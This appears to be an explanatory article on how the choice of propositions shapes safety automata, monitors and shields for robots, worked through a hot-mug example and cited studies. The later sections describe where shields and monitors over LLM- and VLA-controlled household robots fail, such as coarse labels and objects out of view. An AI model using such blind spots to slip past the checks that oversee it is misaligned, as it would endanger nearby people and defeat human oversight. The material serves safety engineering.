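# Choosing how fine the propositions in a robot's safety automata should be

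## How propositions, safety automata and shields work together

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that checks whether a robot keeps to a safety rule. At every moment it reads a short description of the situation, and once the robot has broken the rule it enters a violation state that it never leaves. The description is a set of true-or-false statements, such as "the arm is holding a mug" or "the robot is near a person". Engineers choose these statements before they write the rule. If the statements are too coarse, the rule cannot express some dangers, but if they are too fine, the models that a computer has to search become very large.

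The same mechanism leads from such statements to a blocked action in both cases, and an example with one robot and one rule is enough to show it.

### From the robot's state to a label

A robot arm on a wheeled base shares a floor of 5 by 5 cells with one person. The full state has five parts: the robot's cell, the person's cell, the gripper (empty or holding a mug), the mug's contents (cold or hot) and its lid (on or off). That makes 25 × 25 × 8 = 5,000 states. The person could be scalded whenever the arm holds an open mug of hot liquid and the robot is in the person's cell or one of the eight around it. On each axis of the grid, 13 of the 25 pairs of coordinates differ by at most one, so 13 × 13 = 169 of the 625 position pairs are this close. One of the eight combinations of gripper, contents and lid is dangerous, so 169 of the 5,000 states are dangerous.

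A rule about this danger is built from propositions, the smallest statements a rule can use. A proposition comes from a predicate, which is a true-or-false test with open places for objects. For example, filling the places in near(x, y) can give near(robot, person). *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example "The robot is at a safe distance from a human", a proposition whose truth depends on both the robot and the people around it. The rules' vocabulary is the finite set of propositions they can use. The mug example has four, abbreviated from here on to *holding*, *near*, *hot* and *lid_off*.

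The labelling function maps each full state to its label, the set of propositions true in that state. If the robot holds a closed mug of hot tea two cells from the person, the label is {holding, hot}. Four independent propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 labels, and all 16 occur here. The eight labels that contain *near* each cover 169 states, and the other eight each cover 456.

A rule cannot distinguish between two states with the same label. If one is dangerous and the other harmless, they form an indistinguishable pair, and the rule must either miss the danger or over-block, meaning that it forbids harmless behaviour too. The mug example has no such pair yet, because the label with all four propositions covers exactly the 169 dangerous states, but such an exact match is rare for real hazards.

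### Rules over time and bad prefixes

Most safety rules concern sequences of moments. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four operators are enough for the rules that follow.

| Operator | Meaning | Example with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later moment | always not (holding and near and hot and lid_off) |
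| next p | p holds at the next moment | always (if near, then next not lid_off) |
| p until q | q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it | (not holding) until (not lid_off) |
| p weak until q | the same, except that q may never come, and then p holds forever | (not holding) weak until (not lid_off) |

The last two rows both require the arm to leave the mug alone while the lid is off, but they differ in a way that matters for safety. The version with "until" also requires the lid to go on eventually, and no finite history can violate that requirement, because the lid may still go on later.

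Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define safety rules using bad prefixes. A bad prefix for a rule is a finite sequence of labels such that every infinite sequence beginning with it breaks the rule. A rule is a safety rule if every violation contains a bad prefix. For "always p", the bad prefixes are the finite sequences in which p is false at least once. A formula is a safety formula if its only temporal operators are "always" and "next" and "not" applies only to single propositions. Formulas with "until" are not safety formulas in general, but "p weak until q" is one when p and q contain no temporal operators. It can be written as "q V (p or q)", where V is Kupferman and Vardi's symbol for the dual of until.

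Bad prefixes are what make a finite machine sufficient. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) describes the route: negate the safety formula, build a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly its bad prefixes, and swap the roles of accepting and rejecting states to get the safety automaton. The mug rule, "always not (holding and near and hot and lid_off)", gives an automaton with two states:

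```
         any other label                                      any label
              +----+                                            +----+
              |    v                                            |    v
start ----> [   OK   ] -- {holding, near, hot, lid_off} --> [  VIOLATED  ]
```

Fifteen of the sixteen labels keep the automaton in OK. The sixteenth moves it to VIOLATED, where it stays whatever labels follow. For a rule like this, the automaton only needs to track whether the violation has happened. A rule like "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds" needs extra states to count the seconds.

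### From a monitor to a shield

The simplest use of this automaton is as a monitor, which runs alongside the robot, reads the labels and reports a violation. A monitor needs only the labelling function and the automaton, but it raises the alarm only when the bad prefix is complete. By then the robot is already beside the person with an open mug of hot tea.

A shield blocks or replaces actions after which a violation could no longer be prevented, so it has to act while the history still contains no violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. An automaton over labels cannot work out when to brake on its own, because that depends on the car's speed and brakes. A shield therefore also needs a model of how the situation can develop.

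Bloem and others proposed in 2015 to attach a shield to a system at run time. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward and will try dangerous actions if nothing stops it. Their construction takes as input a safety automaton and a state abstraction, which groups the robot's full states into finitely many abstract states and records which abstract states each action can lead to from each one.

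1. Combine the two into a product, whose states are pairs of an abstract state and an automaton state. One step in the product is a step of the robot model together with the automaton's reading of the corresponding label.
2. Treat the product as a game. One player chooses the robot's actions and the other chooses everything the robot does not control. The robot's player wins if the automaton never reaches its violation state.
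3. Find the winning region, the product states from which the robot's player can win whatever the opponent does. One way is to begin with all states that are not violations, delete every state in which each action might lead outside the set, and repeat until no deletion remains.
4. In each winning state, allow exactly those actions whose every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

Games of this kind take comparatively little computation to solve. The solving time grows linearly with the size of the game graph (*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*), so the main concern is the size of the product. Alshiekh and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds to compute a shield for a robot on a 15 by 9 grid with a moving obstacle.

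Suppose that in each step of the game for the mug, the robot can stay put, roll one cell in any direction, or use its arm to grasp the mug, set it down, fit the lid or take it off. The person then moves at most one cell in any direction and never touches the mug. The automaton then reads the resulting label. For now, the abstraction keeps all 5,000 states separate.

Suppose the robot is in a corner, holding an open mug of hot tea, and the person is three cells away along the wall. The label is {holding, hot, lid_off} and the automaton is in OK. If the robot rolls one cell towards the person, the distance drops to two, and if the person then steps forward, the next label will contain all four propositions. The shield therefore blocks that roll, and it blocks the diagonal roll for the same reason. It allows the robot to stay put, because the person can come no closer than two cells and the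 arm can still fit the lid in the next step. It also allows rolling along the other wall, fitting the lid and setting the mug down.

Because the arm can always close the mug or put it down in one step, all 4,831 harmless states are winning. If the arm could do neither, a person who moves as fast as the robot could corner it on a floor this small, so every state with an open hot mug in the gripper would be losing, however far away the person stands. The winning region would shrink to 4,375 states, and the shield would have to block the grasp itself. The rule, its vocabulary and its automaton are the same in both versions, which differ only in what the robot can do.

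A preemptive shield gives the program that picks the actions a list of allowed ones to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the program's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works even with a finished controller that can't be retrained. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is preemptive and supplies a yes-or-no mask over the actions at each training step. One of its test cases resembles the mug example, with an agent on a grid that must reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) warn that "shield" has an older meaning in runtime enforcement, where the component overwrites a system's outputs once they violate the specification instead of blocking an action before it has any effect.

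### How far the guarantee reaches

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. The second claim means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would carry a positive probability of breaking the rule whatever the robot did afterwards. Different abstractions allow different environments, so shields for the same rule can differ considerably in how much they block, even though each interferes as little as possible under its own abstraction.

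Correctness also depends on the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won for the robot, and the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the mug shield assumes that a person moves one cell per step, so someone who runs two cells can end up next to the open mug even when the shield works as designed.

The guarantee is also absolute, meaning that it holds for every step the model permits the person to take. Designers who find this too cautious can assign probabilities to the person's steps and accept a small risk. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can in general keep the risk below a given limit without interfering with some safe controllers. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next states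 with fixed probabilities.) In their proof, the robot randomly ends up on one of two branches, each of which offers a risky action. The overall risk stays within the limit only if the controller would take the risky action on at most one branch. A shield's decisions depend only on the branch that occurred, so it cannot distinguish a controller that would take the risk on one branch from one that would take it on both. The mug example uses the absolute guarantee.

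### The vocabulary and the state abstraction are separate choices

Labels already divide the state space into groups, so designers can use each group as an abstract state. Tumova and colleagues describe this as one way to build a model of the robot. They add that designers can also divide the environment into finer cells, as long as no cell contains states with different labels.

A water tank example in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the finer option is often worth having. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Apart from the valve's position, the rules use three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99. The abstraction divides the level into 100 one-litre steps. The safety automaton has six states besides its error state, and the game has 602: 600 pairs of an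 automaton state and a water level, one merged error state, and one merged state for behaviour outside the abstraction. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could overfill the tank. The rules don't mention 93 litres, and they give 94 litres and 50 litres the same label, but the shield can treat those two levels differently because the abstraction separates them.

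In the mug example, an abstraction with only 16 states, one for each label, makes the shield more restrictive than necessary. The abstract state {holding, hot, lid_off} covers 456 full states, with the person two to four cells away. In 192 of them the person is two cells away and can become near in a single step, so the shield must assume that this could happen in all 456. It forbids the robot to stand still with an open hot mug even when the person is in the opposite corner, and permits only fitting the lid or setting the mug down. The 5,000-state version allows standing still in the other 264 full states.

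The 16-state model has a run in which the robot stays put four cells from the person and is near that person one step later. The detailed model has no such run, so the run is a spurious counterexample, a failure that exists only in the abstraction. Splitting the abstract state by distance would remove it. This is a refinement, which means adding or splitting propositions or abstract states to distinguish cases that were treated alike. This particular refinement doesn't change the wording of the rule.

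Current work keeps the same division. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a function maps the robot's state to an abstract state, a monitor tracks the history, and the shield uses only their outputs to determine the allowed choices.

Refining the abstraction cannot make up for a missing proposition, though. If the engineers had left out *lid_off*, a shield computed on all 5,000 states would predict every movement of the lid correctly, but the rule still could not refer to the lid.

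## Dangers that a coarse vocabulary cannot express

The problem with leaving *lid_off* out of the vocabulary is a general one. If two histories produce the same sequence of labels, every rule over that vocabulary gives them the same verdict, no matter how complex the rule is or how much memory its automaton has.

### Same labels, same verdict

Suppose two histories of full states, s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ and t₀, t₁, ..., tₙ, satisfy L(sᵢ) = L(tᵢ) at every moment i, where L is the labelling function. Any safety automaton starts in the same state on both histories. Its next state depends only on its current state and the next label, so by induction it is in the same state on both at every moment. It therefore reaches its violation state on both histories or on neither.

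The limit also applies to temporal formulas that are not safety rules. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a formula's truth using only the sequence of labels. A proposition holds at a moment if that moment's label contains it, and each operator combines the truth values of smaller formulas. The sequence also omits the robot's actions, so a formula cannot distinguish a gentle grasp from a violent one unless some proposition differs between them.

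An invariant is a rule of the form "always not B", where B combines propositions with "and", "or" and "not". A label class is the set of all states that share one label. Because B is either true in every state of a class or false in every state, an invariant forbids either the whole class or none of it. It can therefore match a danger exactly only if the dangerous states make up one or more whole classes, in which case B can list the labels of those classes. Otherwise, some class contains both safe and dangerous states, and the designer has to choose between blocking the safe ones too and allowing the dangerous ones.

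### What each missing proposition costs

If the mug robot's vocabulary contains only *holding* and *near*, all 169 dangerous states fall into the class where both are true. That class has 169 × 4 = 676 states, because it also contains the 507 harmless states in which the robot holds a closed or cold mug near the person.

| Propositions in the ban | States forbidden | Harmless states forbidden | Dangerous states permitted | What the robot can bring to the person |
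|---|---|---|---|---|
| *holding*, *near* | 676 | 507 | 0 | nothing |
| *holding*, *near*, *hot* | 338 | 169 | 0 | cold drinks |
| *holding*, *near*, *hot*, *lid_off* | 169 | 0 | 0 | cold drinks, closed hot drinks |
| no ban | 0 | 0 | 169 | anything, including open hot drinks |

With the two-proposition vocabulary, no invariant lies between the first row and the last, so the designer can only rule out deliveries altogether or allow all 169 dangerous states.

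How much the ban grows depends on which proposition is left out. If the designer starts from the full set of four and drops one of *holding*, *hot* or *lid_off*, the ban grows from 169 to 338 states. Dropping *near* instead raises it to 625, because the robot is then forbidden to hold an open hot drink anywhere on the floor. The increase is larger because *near* is true for only 27% of the position pairs, while each of the others is true in half of the states.

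A shield would block more than these counts show, because it acts one step ahead. Suppose the rule bans "holding and near" and the robot is holding a closed mug of cold water two cells from the person. If the robot stands still and the person steps toward it, the rule is broken, so the shield forbids standing still. With 192 position pairs two cells apart and four combinations of contents and lid, there are 768 states in which the robot is holding a mug at this distance, and only 192 of them involve an open hot mug. In the other 576, the shield removes a harmless action, in addition to keeping the robot out of the 507 harmless states that the rule itself forbids.

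State counts also give every state equal weight. A robot that mostly carries cold water would encounter the 507 harmless states far more often than one that serves only tea, so how much omitting *hot* matters in practice depends on the robot's work.

### Memory in place of a missing proposition

Two states with the same label can have different pasts, and a rule over time can make use of that. Suppose the robot has no thermometer, so *hot* is unavailable, but a sensor on the kettle detects when the arm fills the mug from it. The vocabulary can then contain *filling*, which is true during the pour. The rule becomes "always (if filling, then always not (holding and near and lid_off))", and three states are enough for its automaton:

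```
             filling               holding, near and lid_off
[ UNFILLED ] -------> [ FILLED ] ----------------------------> [ VIOLATED ]
```

The automaton starts in UNFILLED and stays there until a label contains the propositions on an outgoing arrow. A label with all four propositions takes it straight to VIOLATED. The state FILLED records a fact that the current label no longer contains. A mug of tea and a mug of cold water now have the same label but different label histories, so the rule can treat them differently.

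This works only if the missing fact can be determined from the label history. That is, whenever two histories have the same labels, either both end in danger or neither does. A finite automaton must also be able to track the relevant part of the history.

The first condition fails when the mug becomes hot in a way the sensor does not detect. A person may heat it in a microwave, or the robot may start its shift with a full mug already on the counter. The labels are then the same as in a history with cold water, so no automaton over this vocabulary can detect the danger. Starting the automaton in FILLED would be safer, but the robot could then never bring anyone an open cold drink.

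The automaton is also too restrictive once the tea cools, because it never leaves FILLED. It still treats the mug as hot even after someone has washed it and filled it with water. The designer could add a timer that returns the automaton to UNFILLED after 30 minutes. At one label per second, the timer needs 1,800 counting states, and it is safe only if every drink cools within that time. With several mugs, the designer also needs a separate proposition for each, such as filling(mug1), because otherwise the automaton cannot connect the pour with the mug that the robot later picks up.

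### When a shield on merged states is sound and least restrictive

A shield can also lose distinctions through its state abstraction, even when the labels are fine enough. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives precise conditions under which merging states does no harm. In its setting, the designer sets a limit p on the probability of breaking the rule. Because the exact transition probabilities may be unknown, the model gives a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and the shield assumes the worst one in each set.

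An abstraction may merge two states if

- they have the same label and the same available actions, and
- each action leads, from both, to the same set of distributions over the next abstract state.

Given such an abstraction, the shield uses an upper bound on the probability of violation from each pair of abstract state and automaton state. This bound must be at most p at the start. The shield stores the automaton state and a violation budget, the probability of violation that the robot may still use up. It permits a choice of action, possibly a random one, if the expected budget needed afterwards stays within the current budget even under the worst distributions. The paper proves that any controller that obeys the shield keeps the probability of violation at or below p in the detailed model too. The shield also always leaves the robot at least one permitted choice.

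The 16-state abstraction of the mug example breaks the second condition because it merges states where the person is two cells away with states where the person is four cells away. Its shield was too restrictive but still safe, because it was built for the worst case in every merged state. If the designer had modelled the merged state on the person four cells away, the shield would have allowed the robot to stand still while a person was about to step next to the mug.

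A second theorem shows that for every safe controller of the detailed model, some controller that obeys the shield earns nearly as much reward. If the total reward never exceeds B in absolute value, the loss is at most 2Bε, where ε depends on how far the shield's upper bound on risk lies above the exact worst-case value. If the bound equals that value, ε is zero. "Least restrictive" here means that obeying the shield loses no reward, which is weaker than permitting every action that some safe controller might take.

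This theorem also requires each abstract history that can occur to be compatible with only one detailed history, which is trivially true if the abstraction merges nothing. The condition fails if, for example, the robot receives a red or a blue mug with equal probability and the abstraction ignores colour. Merging the colours still satisfies both conditions for soundness. Suppose the limit p is 1% and a shortcut past the person carries a 2% risk of violation with either mug, but only red deliveries are urgent enough to earn a reward for taking it. A controller that takes the shortcut exactly when the mug is red is safe, because its overall risk is 1%. The shield, however, assigns one budget to the merged state. If that budget is 1%, the shield permits the shortcut with a red mug only half the time, so the robot earns half of what it safely could. Choosing the budget at random does not help,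 because the draw is independent of the colour.

The absolute guarantee has no budget to divide. If merged states meet the two conditions, the step-by-step deletion that computes the winning region removes either all of them or none. An action that is certainly safe in one of them is then certainly safe in the others, and the shield blocks nothing that the detailed model would allow.

Using estimated probabilities preserves soundness as long as the true probabilities lie inside the estimated sets, but wide sets make the shield more cautious. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples produced sets so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

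### Ten object states for a whole household

In practice, vocabularies often come from whatever a simulator records. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that checks the plans and movements of household robots controlled by large language models. In one test, a language model has to translate safety instructions into temporal logic. The prompt permits ten object states: closed, open, on, off, sitting, lying, dirty, clean, plugged in and plugged out. The model may combine these with listed relations between objects and with actions.

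That is enough for many household rules. Some of the team's rule templates ban liquid next to sophisticated electronics and flammable objects next to a fire source that is on. Others forbid putting unwashed food in the cooker and require an unplugged appliance to stay off until someone plugs it in again.

Other templates need states that are missing from the list:

| Danger | What a rule would need | Available among the ten states? |
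|---|---|---|
| Drinking a liquid that is too hot | *hot* | no |
| Opening an oven that is on without wearing mitts | *on* for the oven, *occupied* for the mitts | only *on* |
| Touching a stove soon after it has gone off | *hot*, or a memory of *on* | only through memory |
| Leaving the oven on for more than ten minutes | *on* and a clock | only *on* |

The third row, which is not one of the team's templates, has the same structure as the kettle. A stove that was turned off a minute ago and one that has been cold all day are both labeled *off*. A rule can keep the robot's hand away for a fixed number of steps after *on* turns false, but it won't trigger if the stove was turned off before the monitor started, because the monitor has no record of the change.

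The danger in the last row depends on time, which the vocabulary leaves out. The available template requires only that a dangerous appliance that is on must eventually be off. Like the "until" rule for the mug's lid, this rule has no bad prefixes, so a safety automaton cannot enforce it. Adding a ten-minute deadline would make it a safety rule. Zhan and colleagues leave out deadlines because, they say, the simulators for such robots do not keep time accurately enough. They also leave out heat exposure and the deformation of objects, because checking those would need finer physics.

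The framework also checks behaviour at two levels of detail, and some dangers appear only at the finer one. In one run, the robot's plan was to pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. Nothing in that sequence breaks a rule about objects and their states. During execution, however, the robot hit something as it opened the cabinet while holding the bottle. At the level of the plan, a run with the collision is indistinguishable from one without it. Swapping the two actions would not reliably help, because the open cabinet door might then block the way to the bottle.

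Measured safety was much lower at the finer level. For the language model Claude Sonnet 4, 91.2% of valid plans were free of violations, compared with 26.9% of executed trajectories. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 89.9% and 67.3%. The two tests used different simulators and tasks, so we cannot attribute the gap to the vocabulary alone. Part of it arises because execution is harder.

A case study with candles shows both kinds of error in a single rule, which forbids a lit candle within half a metre of anything flammable. In 100 attempts at 20 candle tasks, GPT-5 never finished the task without a violation. The team then added a simple shield that puts the candle out whenever a flammable object is visible within a fixed radius. The shield helped when the object was in plain view, but it failed on most of the tasks. One reason was that a towel behind the robot produced no warning, and the robot's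 observations were the same as in a room without a towel. The shield also did not enforce other rules, such as those on collisions with doors. The team points out that the shield can also over-block, for example when the task is to light a table that has flammable objects on it. A candle inside a glass lantern might be acceptable there, but a vocabulary of "lit" and "close" gives it the same label as an open flame.

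### What "task done" and "no violation" conceal

The argument about labels also applies to evaluations. An evaluation that records only whether the robot finished its task does not distinguish a clean run from one in which the robot broke a glass. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included several people who had worked on SENTINEL, measured how often this matters.

Their benchmark has 200 household tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as taking a cup from a crowded table or closing a jar before lifting it. Each task has an original version and four variations, which gives 1,000 scenarios. The robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Safety automata read propositions computed directly from the simulator's physical state. The automata only monitor the robot, and a run continues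 after a violation, so task completion and rule violations are separate results.

Four models fine-tuned on successful, safe demonstrations still violated the rules in 6 to 21% of the runs in which they completed the task. Two of them had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%) but different violation rates (23.8% and 17.5%), so success rates alone would not reveal the difference in safety.

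Counting violations alone is misleading in a different way. Three models without the extra training looked 78 to 83% safe, although they completed almost no tasks. In many of their runs, the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues therefore recorded a third fact, *engaged*, which becomes true when any part of the arm first touches such an object. These models caused violations in 30 to 54% of the runs where they engaged.

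The overall violation rate is the share of engaged runs multiplied by the violation rate among them. Extra training raised the model π0.5's engagement from 41% to 84% and lowered its violation rate among engaged runs from 54% to 21%, so its overall rate fell only from about 22% to 18%. The model SmolVLA's overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, even though its rate among engaged runs fell. Without the proposition *engaged*, a reader could conclude that training made SmolVLA handle objects more dangerously, when it had mainly made the model act more often. A person sharing a kitchen with the robot might still care more about the overall rate, because it measures how often something goes wrong.

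These percentages come from a simulated arm. The team also ran three of the models on a physical arm and compared the results in twelve matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs in each. The correlation between simulation and hardware was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. A human operator judged the physical runs, because the automata need the simulator's state to compute their labels.

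The verdicts also depend on the propositions behind them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. None of the benchmark's rules mentions temperature or a person nearby. The rule for jars uses the "weak until" operator to require that the jar stay on the table until it is closed. Once the robot has closed the jar, this part of the rule is satisfied for good, so the robot could reopen the jar in mid-air without violating it. The designers could close this gap without adding a proposition, because the existing vocabulary can express the stricter invariant "always (on the table or closed)".

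The proposition for spilling, by contrast, merges cases that no rule can separate afterwards. It becomes true only when a container has lost more than 15% of its liquid. A robot that jolts a tenth of the boiling water out of a pan therefore gets the same label as one that spills nothing, as long as the pan stays within 15 degrees of upright.

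## What a fine vocabulary costs

Adding a proposition that is true once a container has lost 5% of its liquid would distinguish the jolted pan of boiling water from a pan that spills nothing. For each container, this would raise the number of possible labels by half rather than double it, because a container that has lost 15% has also lost 5%. If the rule used the new proposition in place of the old one, its automaton would stay the same size. Labels, propositions, automata and the combined model grow for different reasons, though people often call all such growth "state explosion", and reducing one can leave the others as large as before.

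### Labels

With n independent propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, so the mug's four propositions give 16, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Most vocabularies have far fewer labels because some propositions exclude others. If at most one proposition in a group of m can be true at a time, as with "in the kitchen" and "in the lab", the group multiplies the number of labels by m + 1 instead of 2ᵐ. Twelve propositions in three such groups of four therefore allow 5³ = 125 labels, compared with 4,096 if they were independent.

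Tumova and colleagues use a running example of a floor plan with eight propositions: five for rooms, and one each for an epoxy floor, wifi coverage and a charger. Eight propositions could give 256 labels, but the model built from the labelled floor plan has ten states, so at most ten labels occur.

A monitor reads one label at a time, so having more possible labels does not add to its work. The number of labels matters when a program writes out the automaton as a table with one row for each combination of state and label. With twenty propositions, even a two-state automaton needs about 2.1 million rows.

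### Objects and pairs of objects

Vocabularies become long mainly because engineers fill each predicate's places with every available object. With k objects, u one-place predicates and b two-place predicates whose order matters, there are uk + bk(k − 1) propositions. For u = 6 and b = 3:

| Objects | One-place propositions | Two-place propositions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 10 | 60 | 270 | 330 |
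| 20 | 120 | 1,140 | 1,260 |
| 40 | 240 | 4,680 | 4,920 |

Doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the two-place predicates soon account for almost all the propositions. A single three-place predicate, such as between(x, y, z), would add 6,840 propositions for 20 objects.

Designers can halve the number of propositions for a symmetric predicate such as near(x, y) by using one per unordered pair of objects. They can also limit which objects may fill each argument of a predicate. If only 4 of the 20 objects are containers, inside(x, y) needs 19 × 4 = 76 propositions instead of 380.

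Rules multiply in the same way. A rule with two variables, such as "never put x on y while y is hot", becomes 380 rules when there are 20 objects. Whether that is a problem depends on the automata, because any number of invariants can be joined into one.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) automates this step for simulated household robots. One language model chooses the robot's actions, and a second reviews finished runs and writes temporal-logic rules that block wasteful or failing actions in later runs. A program generates the propositions from templates for each object (*open*, *frozen*, *soaked* and so on), for each ordered pair of objects (*inside*, *next to*, *on top of*, *under*) and for actions. Actions on two objects, such as placing one inside another, also get a proposition for every ordered pair. Twenty objects form 380 ordered pairs, so the four relations and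 four two-object actions the paper lists would alone produce 8 × 380 = 3,040 propositions.

The program never creates most of these propositions. It starts with those that the goal and the safety rules need, and adds another only when it detects the corresponding action or observation in a trial run. The vocabulary therefore grows with what has happened in the trials instead of with the square of the number of objects. This works well for rules about wasted effort, which can be learned from runs where it occurred, but less well for safety, because a dangerous state that never arose in the trials gets no proposition unless the designer included it from the start.

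### Automata

Every invariant, like the mug rule, needs only two states, however many propositions it uses. An automaton needs more states when it must record more of the past. The state counts in the table include the violation state.

| Rule | Propositions | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|
| the mug rule, "always not (holding and near and hot and lid_off)" | 4 | 2 |
| "always not B", where B combines 100 propositions | 100 | 2 |
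| whenever p holds, q must hold at the next moment | 2 | 3 |
| whenever p holds, q must hold within ten moments | 2 | 12 |
| whenever p holds, q must hold exactly ten moments later | 2 | 1,025 |
| the parcel rule described below, with four describing propositions | 5 | 65,538 |

The fourth and fifth rules differ in when q must follow p. For "within ten moments", the automaton only has to track the age of the oldest unanswered p, since one q answers every earlier p. For "exactly ten moments later", each p needs its own q, so the automaton has to record whether p was true at each of the last ten moments. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus the violation state.

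The worst case is far larger. Kupferman and Vardi proved that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula of length n may need a doubly exponential number of states. Their upper bound is 2^(2^n) and their lower bound is 2^(2^√n), up to constants in the exponents.

A simplified version of Kupferman and Vardi's construction shows where the growth comes from. A robot looks at one parcel per moment, and d propositions such as *heavy* and *fragile* describe it. When somebody first presses a stop button, the parcel in view must not match the description of any earlier one. The automaton has to record which of the 2ᵈ possible descriptions have appeared, so it needs one state for each set of descriptions. There are 256 such sets for d = 3, 65,536 for d = 4, and about 4.3 billion for d = 5. Each new proposition lengthens the formula by only a fixed amount. The original rule compares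 strings of zeros and ones spread over several moments. The length of its formula is roughly the square of the string's length, which is why the lower bound contains a square root.

Part of the automaton's size comes from requiring it to detect every bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi suggested using a "fine" automaton instead, which detects at least one bad prefix of every violation but may do so late. Kupferman and Lampert later proved, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, that every safety formula has a fine automaton of singly exponential size.

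A late alarm is a drawback for a monitor, but a shield could tolerate it, because a robot that always avoids the violation state never completes a violation. However, these smaller automata are nondeterministic, so the same label can lead to several next states, and the game behind a shield generally needs a deterministic automaton. Converting a nondeterministic automaton with m states into a deterministic one can produce up to 2ᵐ states, which can reintroduce the second exponential.

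Few engineers write anything like the parcel rule, and Tumova and colleagues report that automata for temporal formulas are usually much smaller in practice than the worst case. Tool builders can also keep automata small by restricting the form of the rules. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot tasks with deadlines. Each basic timing pattern has a ready-made automaton of constant size, and the planner combines these automata only where the task contains "and" or "or". In LogicGuard, every learned rule has the form "whenever s holds, a must (or must not) be the next action", and the automaton for such a rule needs three states.

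### Ten monitors or one automaton

Suppose a robot has ten rules of that form. Ten separate monitors have 30 states in total, and each stores only its current state at run time. A single automaton for all ten rules needs a state for every combination, up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The full number of states is needed only to track exactly which rules have failed. If any violation counts as failure, all combinations that contain one can merge into a single state, leaving 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1,025 states. Relations between the rules can reduce this further. For example, if each rule is triggered by the robot being in a different room, at most one rule can be waiting for its next action at a time. The combined automaton then has 12 states: one with nothing pending, one for each of the ten rules, and the violation state.

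Monitors can stay separate because each reports only on its own rule, but a shield has to find an action that is safe under all ten rules. Ten separate shields might each permit some actions but have no permitted action in common.

In experiments, the combined automaton quickly became too large to build. In *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis*, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) built 4,500 random specifications, each made by joining one to ten smaller ones with "and". Two programs, SPOT and MONA, had 120 seconds to turn each specification into an automaton. SPOT, which lists transitions explicitly, converted none with more than four parts. MONA, which stores transitions in the compressed form described below, converted some with more. The failed cases ran out of memory, so more time would not have helped.

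### The product with the robot model

The product of a robot model with S abstract states and an automaton with Q states has up to S × Q states. The mug robot's model has 5,000 states, so its product with the two-state mug rule has up to 10,000. The maximum would be about 5.1 million with the "exactly ten moments later" rule, and about 295 million with the unmerged automaton for ten rules.

Each product state also has up to 117 outgoing steps to check, because the mug robot has at most 13 actions and the person at most 9 moves. The time to solve the game grows in proportion to the size of the whole graph, so the game takes longer to solve with more states, actions or moves.

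A proposition that no rule uses leaves every automaton unchanged, but it can still enlarge the product through the robot model if designers build the abstract states from the labels. Suppose the mug robot's vocabulary gains *red*, for the colour of the mug, and no rule refers to colour. The abstraction grows from 16 states to 32. With ten such propositions, it would have 16,384. In the floor plan of Tumova and colleagues, the edge of the wifi range runs through the lab and the office. If the rules no longer used the wifi proposition, it would still divide both rooms in two.

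A designer can safely delete an unused proposition like *red* before building the model, but some unused propositions help the shield predict what comes next. Let *within_two* be true when the person is at most two cells away. The mug rule does not use it. Because *near* implies *within_two*, adding it gives 8 × 3 = 24 labels instead of 32. A shield built on these 24 abstract states can let the robot stand still with an open hot mug when the person is more than two cells away. The 16-state shield, which lacks *within_two*, blocks this unnecessarily.

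If the abstraction already separates all 5,000 states, *within_two* adds nothing, since its value follows from the positions.

### What symbolic methods save

A two-state automaton can be written without the table of 2.1 million rows by putting a formula, called a guard, on each arrow instead of listing labels. The mug rule's arrow to VIOLATED has the guard "holding and near and hot and lid_off". In a vocabulary of 30 independent propositions, this guard covers 2²⁶ labels, about 67 million, because the other 26 propositions can each be true or false.

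Programs usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, graphs where each node tests one variable and has one exit for true and one for false. A diagram stores repeated parts only once and omits variables that don't affect the result. The mug guard therefore needs four test nodes whether the vocabulary has four propositions or four hundred.

The states can have the same compact form. *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019) defines a symbolic automaton, in which each state is a binary number, so S states need log₂ S bits, rounded up. Each bit has a decision diagram that gives its next value from the current bits and the label. The 59,049 state combinations of ten monitors fit in 16 bits.

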